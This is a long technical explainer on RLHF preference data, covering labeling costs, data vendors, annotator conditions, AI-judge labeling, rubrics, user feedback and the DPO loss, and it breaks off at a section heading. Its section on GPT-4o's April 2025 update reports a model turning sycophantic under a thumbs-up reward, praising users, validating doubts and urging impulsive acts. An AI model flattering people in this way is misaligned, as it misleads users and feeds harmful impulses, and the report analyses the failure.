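Retraining on fresh comparisons has become standard among teams that can afford it. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming". Old comparisons still have some value. For Llama 2, Meta added public comparisons between other models' responses and saw no harm from them. For Llama 3, Meta trained reward models on all its comparisons but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization.

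*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to keep the old comparisons. Researchers usually train the policy and the reward model together and check only whether that policy behaves well. McKinney and colleagues froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, they varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons the same. When the first policy trained longer between rounds, it performed better, but the new policies performed worse.

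The likely explanation is that a well-trained first policy supplies mostly good runs to compare, so the reward model learns little about the range between bad and good, which a new policy has to pass through. The experiments used simple tasks and computer-generated labels, and longer training had no such clear effect in a second, simpler environment. The problem may also be milder for language models, because a new policy usually starts from a model that can already write decent responses. Still, a downloaded reward model may work poorly when used to train a different policy.

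### What outsiders cannot study

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and a description of how they were collected. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent collections of human preference data that a developer has released. Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons in 2022, and Bai and colleagues hoped such releases would become standard, but they haven't for leading models.

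Human preference data are scarce partly because vendors' default terms often prohibit buyers from publishing the data they have bought, as Lambert notes. Vendors are also secretive. According to Contrary Research, Data Annotation's website does not mention Surge, which has attributed its secrecy to its clients' demands for confidentiality. Annotators often know little more than the public. An annotator called Katya in ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, never learned whose model she was training or what the project was for. Some of what outsiders know comes from accidental leaks. Two documents meant for Surge's annotators leaked in July 2025, including a list of websites to use and avoid when training Anthropic's Claude.

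The scarcity of preference data limits research. The studies discussed earlier by Sharma and colleagues, Wu, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues all used Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, which contain responses from models that are now very old. A bias in those labels may be weaker, stronger or absent in the data used to train a current model. Outsiders also can't compare two ways of instructing annotators on the same prompts without paying for both. When a company reports that a new training method improved its model, outsiders can't check how much of the improvement came from new comparisons.

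New teams therefore often skip human comparisons and use labels from a language model or somebody else's reward model. This saves money, but fewer people learn to collect human comparisons well as a result.

### Who sells human judgments

Until 2025, Scale AI was a major supplier to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI laboratory. Contrary Research reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale, and that Mercor and Surge picked up much of the business. The customers were concerned about Scale's neutrality. A vendor sees its customers' prompts and instructions, and often responses from their unreleased models, so a competitor with a stake in the vendor might learn about their plans.

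Security worries had a similar effect the following year, when Mercor suffered a data breach in March 2026 and lost Meta as a customer, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Mercor has still grown quickly. In November it announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and claimed a network of more than five million experts (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Only about 30,000 people work for it at a time, so most of the network is people it could call on.

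The table gives Contrary Research's figures for the main vendors. The figures are from different years and some are second-hand, so they can't be used to rank the vendors exactly.

| Vendor | Origin | Latest revenue figure |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Data labeling, 2020 | $1.2 billion in 2024 |
| Scale AI | Data labeling, 2016 | $870 million in 2024 |
| Mercor | Recruiting with AI interviews, 2023 | $2 billion a year in mid-2026 |
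| Handshake | Student recruiting, 2014 | $1 billion a year in 2026 |
| Turing | Placing software engineers, 2018 | About $300 million a year |
| micro1 | Recruiting experts, 2022 | $500 million a year in August 2026 |

Four of the six companies began as recruiting or placement businesses, which fits the shortage of qualified people. Ordinary recruiters take months to find specialists, and AI developers want thousands of them.

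China's largest AI developers also buy from American vendors, spending about $500 million a year, and Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 (The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). They have had trouble with the quality of data bought in China. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan (roughly 20 to 40 US cents). Annotators labeled the first 5% carefully and the rest was filler, so a team that inspected only the first batch would have approved the order. Buyers now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and permanently exclude suppliers whose data doesn't.

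### How annotators work

High hourly rates often come with unpredictable hours. Katya had to install monitoring software before starting at Mercor, and her project stopped without warning two days after she began. A supervisor canceled it a few days later. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed. A screenwriter whose essay Longreads excerpted was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor said it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

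Unpaid time lowers workers' real wages. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker named John said he had spent 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training over three months. With a quarter of his hours unpaid, he needed an advertised rate at least a third above the minimum wage to earn the minimum, but his rate was lower than that.

A class action filed in San Francisco in May 2025 accuses Surge of treating full-time workers as independent contractors and so denying them benefits such as paid vacation and health insurance. It also seeks millions of dollars in unpaid wages. Surge calls the suit "without merit", and the case was still open in August 2026. If Surge lost and had to employ its annotators, comparisons would probably become more expensive.

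These conditions probably affect the data too. Annotators need time to learn a project's guidelines, and when the workforce changes every few weeks, new people have to start over. People who fear sudden dismissal also have a reason to guess what the reviewer wants instead of reporting that a question is unclear. None of these accounts measures the effect. Workers with complaints are also more likely to talk to reporters, so it is hard to know how typical their experiences are.

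### From comparisons to grading criteria

Vendors' revenue is growing, but a shrinking share of the work seems to be choosing between two responses. On her first project, Katya wrote a question a user might ask, then an ideal response, and then a rubric, which is a detailed list of criteria for judging any response to the question. Each task took several hours.

The Verge's report attributes this change to a worry that progress was about to stall. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding intelligent but were still not reliable enough for much real work, except in programming, where rewards are verifiable. AI companies therefore began to pay professionals, billions of dollars in total, to write criteria that could be used in a similar way to score a financial analysis or an advertisement.

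Rubrics also stay useful longer than comparisons, because a rubric is written for a prompt rather than for two particular responses and can be applied to whatever the policy writes later. If a specialist takes four hours to write one at $150 an hour, it costs $600, which is more than the cost of five usable specialist judgments in the estimate above, but developers can then use it to grade thousands of responses. A grader, usually a language model, still has to apply the rubric, and the rubric can omit qualities that an expert would notice when reading a response but didn't think to list.

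The other growing product is the task environment, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent uses software to complete a job and a program or rubric checks the result. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes demand in China moving the same way, from labels to tasks, environments and programs that verify results. In the United States, Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in one year, according to Contrary Research. Surge now markets environments as its biggest product. Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practice in. Foody wrote that part of the new investment would pay for more environments.

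Training still relies mainly on human judgment, but people increasingly judge once, when they design the task, instead of each time the policy writes a new pair of responses. It is harder to specify in advance what makes a response good when the request is open-ended, such as a request for a letter of condolence.

### Whether more comparisons would help

If small, carefully judged datasets work as well as large ones, the cost per comparison matters less. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues thought that reducing the number of comparisons further was already bringing diminishing returns, because the labels for a run cost little more than the computing. Evidence often cited for small datasets comes from the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 2, where Meta set aside millions of examples from other sources, used 27,540 carefully written ones, and got notably better results. Those examples taught the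 model to imitate responses, so they don't show how many comparisons a reward model needs. In fact, Meta concluded from this stage that it could move annotators from writing responses to comparing them.

Better evidence comes from RewardBench's hardest chat questions, where a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 did better than one trained on Anthropic's 2022 data, even though Anthropic's dataset is more than ten times as large. Careful judging may be the reason, but HelpSteer2 also has newer prompts and better responses. The test also measured agreement with a benchmark, not the quality of a policy trained on the reward model.

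However, Llama 2's reward models were still improving when Meta had collected over a million comparisons, and Meta took this as a sign that more data would help. But each weekly batch also contained responses from newer models, and the test set included comparisons from every batch, so the improvement could have come from more data or from newer data. Newer data helped in Anthropic's controlled test, which kept the amount of data fixed.

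The data in short supply therefore seem to be mainly careful comparisons between the current policy's responses, and even a small dataset of these can be expensive. At the prices estimated above, a dataset the size of HelpSteer2-Preference, with three judges per pair, would cost about $320,000 if the judges were generalists and $2.4 million if they were specialists. The team would also need new comparisons once the policy had changed enough.

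## Replacing new human labels

A team that can't afford new human comparisons can get its reward in other ways. It can have a language model compare responses, or collect a few human labels where that model is likely to be wrong. It can reuse published comparisons or a published reward model. It can also use its customers' reactions, or list what a good response must contain and have a model grade responses against that list.

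### Asking a language model to compare

With AI feedback, the policy still writes two responses, but another language model, usually called the judge, compares them instead of a person. A reward model still learns from the comparison. In Liu, Shi and Sun's formulation, the judge's probability of preferring a response replaces the probability that people would prefer it.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) worked out the usual procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The judge's prompt opens with instructions for the task, sometimes followed by a few solved examples. The two responses to compare come next, and the prompt ends with text such as "Preferred Response=". The developer takes the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to 1, so the judge doesn't have to write anything.

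Suppose response A comes first, and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.20. A's share is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Language models often favor a response because of its position, so the developer asks again with the order reversed. Now "2" stands for A and gets 0.44, while "1" gets 0.36, so A's share is 0.55. The label is the average of the two shares, 0.65. Training on it moves A's score minus B's toward ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. Using only the first answer would have moved the difference toward 1.10.

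Swapping the order of the two responses and averaging the results removes only the bias that depends on position. A judge that always gave 80% to the first response would average 50% for each, and the reward model would learn nothing from the pair. A judge that favors long responses will favor the same one in both positions, so the average keeps all of that bias.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had introduced AI feedback at Anthropic the year before, in *Constitutional AI*, to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The model answered, then criticized and rewrote its answer several times, using different written principles. Fine-tuning on the rewritten responses produced the starting policy.

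That policy then generated two responses to each harmful prompt, and a judge chose between them using one of 16 principles, which the researchers drew at random for each pair. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". This gave 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train one reward model.

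The researchers also let the judge reason in writing before it answered. This reasoning usually committed the judge to one option, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by moving every probability into the range from 40% to 60%. A label of 99% trains the score gap toward 4.6, while a label of 60% trains it toward only 0.41.

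Annotators judged the resulting policies more harmless than policies trained on human labels for harm, and about as helpful. The comparison is partly between old and new instructions, so it doesn't quite prove that the judge labeled better than people. The older human labels came from annotators who had often rewarded evasive refusals. For the new test, the team told annotators to prefer responses that explained their objections, and the AI labels came from principles written with that goal in mind. A large part of the method's appeal is that developers can change the instructions without paying for new human labels.

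Lee and colleagues tested AI feedback on three text-generation tasks and found that people preferred the policies trained on AI labels and on human labels at similar rates. The method improved the policy even when the judge was the same model that training started from. Asking the judge for a score during reinforcement learning, without a reward model, worked better than training a reward model on the judge's preferences, but it requires running the judge on every response the policy writes.

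### Equal money for people and models

Most studies of human and AI labels use the same number of each, which hides the difference in price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead spent the same amount of money on each. They estimated the cost of a human comparison at $1.30, based on what an earlier Anthropic project paid its annotators. For a synthetic comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversation and both responses, and a 32-billion-parameter judge picked the winner. This cost 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarization. Almost all of that was for judging, because the judge voted 32 times on each pair in random order.

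They fine-tuned three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the preferred responses and then applied direct preference optimization. Another language model compared the tuned models' responses with reference responses. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on helpfulness. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, after which it stopped. Olmo 3's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000.

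Human data became competitive at $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarization, it never matched synthetic data. Qwen 2.5's win rate fell from 41% without training to 20% after 230 human comparisons, and returned to 41% only after about 6,000. Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data generally did worse than spending it all on the better of the two.

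The experiment is good evidence that synthetic data is the cheaper way to start, but weaker evidence about whether humans or models label better. The two kinds of data contain different prompts and responses as well as different labels, and the models learned to imitate the preferred responses before they learned from the comparisons. The human summarization data dates from 2020, so a policy that imitates it learns from much older summaries. A language model also did the final evaluation, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as the model that labeled the synthetic data. In a check on 50 helpfulness comparisons, the evaluator agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time.

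At the $15 per usable judgment estimated earlier for a generalist, the 10,000 comparisons that made human data competitive would cost $150,000. That estimate is for careful work, though. The level at which synthetic data stops helping might also be higher if a stronger model wrote the synthetic responses.

### Using people where the judge fails

People can correct an AI judge's labels by relabeling only the pairs it probably got wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) starts from AI labels and uses a reward model to find those pairs. After people label them, the reward model is trained again on the corrected data and then relabels the whole dataset. People labeled 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and 7% in OpenAI's summaries, and policies trained on the resulting data had higher win rates than policies trained on human labels for every pair. Adding the same number of human labels to randomly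 chosen pairs did much worse, so the gain came from choosing the right pairs. Results were almost the same with a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to a far larger collection. The team, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the comparisons contain prompts or responses written by language models. The labels varied widely in quality, so the team used people to find out which to trust.

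The work began with 80,000 comparisons from an earlier Skywork dataset. Language models described each comparison's type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a response, and how an annotator should decide. Annotators then used these notes to check labels. They had to use a search engine for facts and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. The team calls the labels that people verified "gold" and those from language models "silver".

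The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million comparisons. Each round went as follows:

1. The team trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For every gold comparison the reward model got wrong, a search picked eight similar comparisons from the unchecked pool. For those it got right, the search picked fewer the more confident the model was. At a confidence of 60% it picked four, and at 90% only one.
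3. Several language models voted on each new comparison, after seeing similar comparisons that people had already labeled.
4. The new labels joined the gold and silver sets, and the next round began.

The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of comparisons without people. The team trained another reward model on gold labels only. A comparison stayed in the dataset if its original label matched the choice of this gold model and also that of either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. That left 26 million comparisons. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the retained labels. If the sample is representative, they would reject about 3.6 million of the full set.

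People verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, or under 2% of the final set. The true number may be nearer 100,000, because fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers themselves, who were unpaid, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. The team estimates that each label cost 10 to 70 cents.

Its experiments suggest that this small share produced most of the improvement. In a single-round test, filtering the data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The next table gives the average score of reward models over all eight rounds, with and without human guidance. "Flipped" means the team also added the rejected comparisons with their labels reversed.

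| Round | No filtering | With people | With people, flipped | Models only | Models only, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

But the annotators had a lot of help, and neither people nor models improved the data much on their own. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, as in most preference projects, their filtering added just 0.4 points to the seed model's score. Adding the notes written by language models raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and AI assistants raised it to 3.2.

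The 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million comparisons averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The project's large language-model judges, all voting together, averaged 86.0 but cost far more per response. The judges were clearly better on correctness, and the reward model was clearly better at matching human votes. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models at scale. Human help may therefore add less today, at least where an answer can be checked.

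### Reusing what others have collected

Some teams skip labeling by making pairs in which the better response is known in advance. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A model answers once with the rule in the prompt and once without it. The first poem becomes the preferred response and the second the rejected one, and the stored prompt includes the rule. The label is free, but it reflects only the rule and would be the same even if the second poem were much better.

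In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia combined published preference pairs with generated ones. Their 82,000 comparisons include about 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, after they removed ties. To generate the other 36,000 or so, they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each prompt to be slightly off topic, so a question about repotting an orchid might become one about watering it. A stronger model answered the altered prompt, and a weaker model answered the original. They used the stronger model's response as the rejected one, since it reads well but doesn't answer the original question.

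The stronger model writes the bad responses so that the reward model can't pick out the good ones by their polish, without checking whether they answer the question. The team also tried asking strong models for responses with subtle errors, but this didn't work. The generated pairs therefore teach the reward model to notice off-topic responses, and probably teach it much less about responses that are on topic but wrong.

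A 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on this mix scored 95.2 on RewardBench, and the team used it to train policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters. But prompts unlike those in the comparisons made training unstable, and including math prompts lowered scores on a math competition by about 2%, so for math the team used programs that check answers instead.

Amazon went further and reused the reward model itself. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 106 billion parameters without paying for any new annotation. Most of the eight training stages use other kinds of reward, but the last is RLHF with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series. For this stage, the team took 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data, without the responses or labels. The policy wrote new responses, and the Skywork model scored them.

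This last stage raised the win rate, as judged by a language model, from 83.1% to 89.1% on a set of hard chat prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Results on the other tests the team monitored changed little. The creative-writing win rate was still below the 60.3% achieved by the version that the base model's developer had released.

Finding suitable prompts took trial and error. Anthropic's unfiltered prompts made the policy worse at coding and following instructions. HelpSteer3's prompts are more varied, but the reward model couldn't score responses to them reliably, and the policy got worse at science. Prompts with many detailed requirements failed for a similar reason. Using a borrowed reward model saves the whole cost of labeling, but the team has to find out where its scores are reliable and can't easily fix the ones that aren't.

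"No new annotation" also describes only Rufus-Air's final stage, which still depends on earlier human work. That stage uses prompts that Anthropic's annotators wrote in 2022 and the Skywork reward model, which depends on the judgments of fewer than 20 people at another company.

### Reactions from users

Anyone who runs a popular chatbot can also collect feedback from its users. Lambert describes the common forms. Users can rate a single response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two drafts and asked which is better, which yields an ordinary comparison, and image generators such as Midjourney learn from which of several pictures a user picks. Public arenas such as Chatbot Arena collect votes. Companies use some of this feedback for training and some only to compare models.

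Such labels cost almost nothing, come from real requests, and are about the company's current models. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is harder to use than a comparison because it rates only one response. A developer can train a model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up and use that as a reward. But few users give ratings, and those who do may differ from those who don't. They are also rating replies to their own messages, the setting in which earlier evidence showed the strongest preference for replies that agree with the user.

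Votes from users can make poor training data. *Rufus-Air* reports that the preferred responses in one set of arena votes were on average 69% longer than the rejected ones (1,055 tokens against 624). In HelpSteer3, which uses instructed annotators, the difference was 18%. When Liu and colleagues trained the same reward model on one public dataset at a time, 100,000 arena votes gave an average score of 61.7, against 68.2 for the much smaller HelpSteer3. The arena votes gave the best score of any dataset on one benchmark, which is made up of other arena votes.

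Banerjee and colleagues got an even worse result with Reddit data. In their dataset, a comment counted as preferred if it had a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post. Models trained on these pairs did worse than the untrained ones in all three model families. A Reddit score also depends on jokes, a community's habits and who happened to see the comment, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's responses.

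### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

The best-known failure of user feedback came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update rolled out on April 24 and 25, and users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI's May 2 account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

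The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses. In some cases, OpenAI saw memory make the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened in general.

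OpenAI hasn't published how it weights its rewards, but a hypothetical example shows how an extra reward can change which response scores higher, even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores an honest response 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.8 higher. If the thumbs reward has half the weight of the main reward, the honest response still leads by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If both have equal weight, the flattering response leads by 0.3, and training pushes the policy toward it.

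OpenAI's usual automatic evaluations mostly looked good before the release, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new model. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned with tone and style. OpenAI released the model based on the positive evaluation and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

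The user trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the responses, and the new reward had trained the model to write responses people like. Neither the reward nor the trial would have detected a fault that pleased users in the moment.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would block a launch on testers' impressions alone, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to offer users an optional early testing phase, give more weight to hands-on checks, and announce more clearly what each update changes. These changes mostly affect how people review a model before release, and the company did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

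### Written criteria as a reward

A rubric is more explicit about what it rewards. If someone asks whether to refinance a mortgage, the rubric might give five points for working out how long the savings take to cover the fees, three for using the interest rates the person mentioned, and two for warning about a penalty for early repayment. A language model checks the response against each item. A response that does only the first two earns 8 points out of 10, so its reward is 0.8. Developers can also show the model the whole list and ask for a single score.

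Language models can write such lists, as can hired professionals. The notes that language models wrote for Skywork's annotators included a short guide to judging each pair. People rated 500 of these guides from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.03. That is decent, but the criteria are still flawed for many prompts.

RewardBench 2 allows a comparison with ordinary reward models. LMUnit, which scores responses against rubrics used like unit tests, led the benchmark's ranking for a while. The figures below come from Liu and colleagues, who built one of the three models.

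| Model | Type | Parameters | Factual accuracy | Following precise instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM | Trained on comparisons | 70 billion | 74.1 | 41.9 | 76.5 |
| LMUnit | Rubrics | 72 billion | 87.2 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Trained on comparisons | 8 billion | 84.6 | 66.2 | 84.1 |

LMUnit, which uses rubrics, clearly outperformed a reward model of similar size. A much smaller model trained on better comparisons then overtook LMUnit. The smaller model's lead was largest on precise instructions, where a checklist ought to help most. The three models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the rubrics.

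Chang and colleagues used both kinds of reward on the same policy, but for different tasks. After they trained instruction following with a rubric-based judge, the score rose from 63.8 to 77.8 on a test of unfamiliar instructions, and from 31.1 to 55.8 on long conversations in which the model has to keep track of earlier requests. They saw no serious gaming of the judge. The Skywork reward model couldn't assess complicated requirements, so they used it only for open-ended chat. This division seems sensible, but they didn't compare the two rewards on the same prompts.

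### Where the human judgment goes

All of these methods need fewer people, but they still depend on human judgment. Bai and colleagues say they aimed to make human supervision more efficient and better targeted, not to remove it. They also admit that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and think a larger group should rewrite them. Outsiders can at least read and argue about a list of 16 principles, which they couldn't do with 100,000 binary labels.

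The choice of judge also matters, though it gets less attention. Banerjee and colleagues had two language models evaluate the same responses. The models agreed on 84% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 66% of the summary comparisons. A team that replaced one model with the other would change about a third of its verdicts on summaries, even with the same instructions.

Even when people still label the data, models now influence what they look for. Skywork's annotators followed guidelines that a language model had written for each pair of responses, instead of recording which response they liked. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes the labels more consistent but may lose minority preferences. A developer can reasonably use such labels to extend its own standards to more cases, but they are a poor measure of what the public wants.

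When people make fewer decisions, each one also affects more labels. In *Constitutional AI*, each principle determined the labels for about 11,400 comparisons on average. At Skywork, if people verified 100,000 comparisons, each of their judgments influenced the labels for about 260 others. A badly worded principle or a blind spot in the judge biases every label it affects in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out as separate annotators' mistakes do.

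## Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons in one step, whereas most of the methods so far first turn them into a reward model and then train the policy against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

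### The best policy under a KL penalty

With the KL penalty, reinforcement learning maximizes the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The solution is the starting policy π₀ with each response reweighted by its reward:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for r:

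r(x, y) = β ln[π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Putting this expression into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π\*.

In the earlier example with two equally likely responses and β = 1, the weights are 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36 for A and 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5 for B. The best policy therefore produces A with probability 1.36 / (1.36 + 0.5) = 73%, as before.

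Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10²¹¹ different summaries of 45 tokens. Reinforcement learning therefore approaches the best policy gradually, by sampling responses and scoring them.

### From the formula to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse. Any policy π is the best policy for some reward, namely β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the constant β ln Z(x) cancels. With y₁ for the preferred response and y₂ for the rejected one, the loss becomes

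loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β ln[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

Everything in it is a probability that a language model can compute. Researchers call β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] the policy's implicit reward.

Here is one comparison partway through training, with β = 0.1:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability under the starting policy | −60 | −55 |
| Log probability now | −58 | −56 |
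| Change | +2 | −1 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.1 |

gap = 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3

probability of the annotator's choice = σ(0.3) = 0.57

loss = −ln 0.57 = 0.55

Before training, both implicit rewards were 0, so the loss was 0.69. The next update raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, each with a weight of 0.1 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.043. As in reward model training, the weight is larger when the model ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

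The policy in the table is still about seven times (e²) as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed since training began, and the rejected response was much more likely at the start.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. If the log probabilities had moved to −62 and −60 instead, the implicit rewards would be −0.2 and −0.5, and the loss would be the same. Both responses would have become less likely, and the probability they lost would have gone to responses that no annotator had compared.

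### What DPO removes and what it keeps

Training with proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually involves four networks: the policy, the starting policy, the reward model and the value function. DPO needs only the first two. It also avoids generating text during training, which is often the slowest part of reinforcement learning. Like supervised fine-tuning, it trains on a fixed dataset, in this case one of comparisons.

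DPO trains on the same kind of comparisons as a reward model, so faults in those comparisons still affect the result. If annotators favored long or flattering responses, DPO makes such responses more likely. It also still assumes that everyone judges responses on the same scale, and it can't learn from the unlabeled prompts that reinforcement learning uses unless someone first generates and labels responses to them.

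When every label favors the same response in a pair, the Bradley–Terry loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows. A reward model's scores stay finite because training stops, and the KL penalty then limits how far they can move the policy. DPO computes the scores from the policy's own probabilities, so further training keeps pushing the rejected response's probability toward zero, whatever the value of β. IPO, a variant of DPO, trains toward a fixed score gap instead.

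### Comparisons on the same data

The first results favored DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In a smaller experiment on writing positive film reviews, DPO got more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

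That last result is mostly evidence about PPO. Both methods are meant to find the same policy, and a perfect optimizer with the true reward could not do worse than the other method. PPO must not have reached the optimum, which supports the complaint that it is hard to tune.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, using Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. For each of five datasets, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, whose reward model was trained on the same comparisons. The table gives the average over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories. The starting policy scored 56.8.

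| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic 2022 | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar (AI feedback) | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (AI feedback) | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outscored DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. Its largest advantages were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, since replacing Anthropic's comparisons with UltraFeedback raised the DPO score by 3.2 points.

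A separate reward model can also be larger than the policy. When Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 53% to 58%, but its overall average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

A developer who picks a method by testing it on small models may pick the wrong one for a larger model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions and reports that the ranking of algorithms changes between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points.

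### Why an extra step could help

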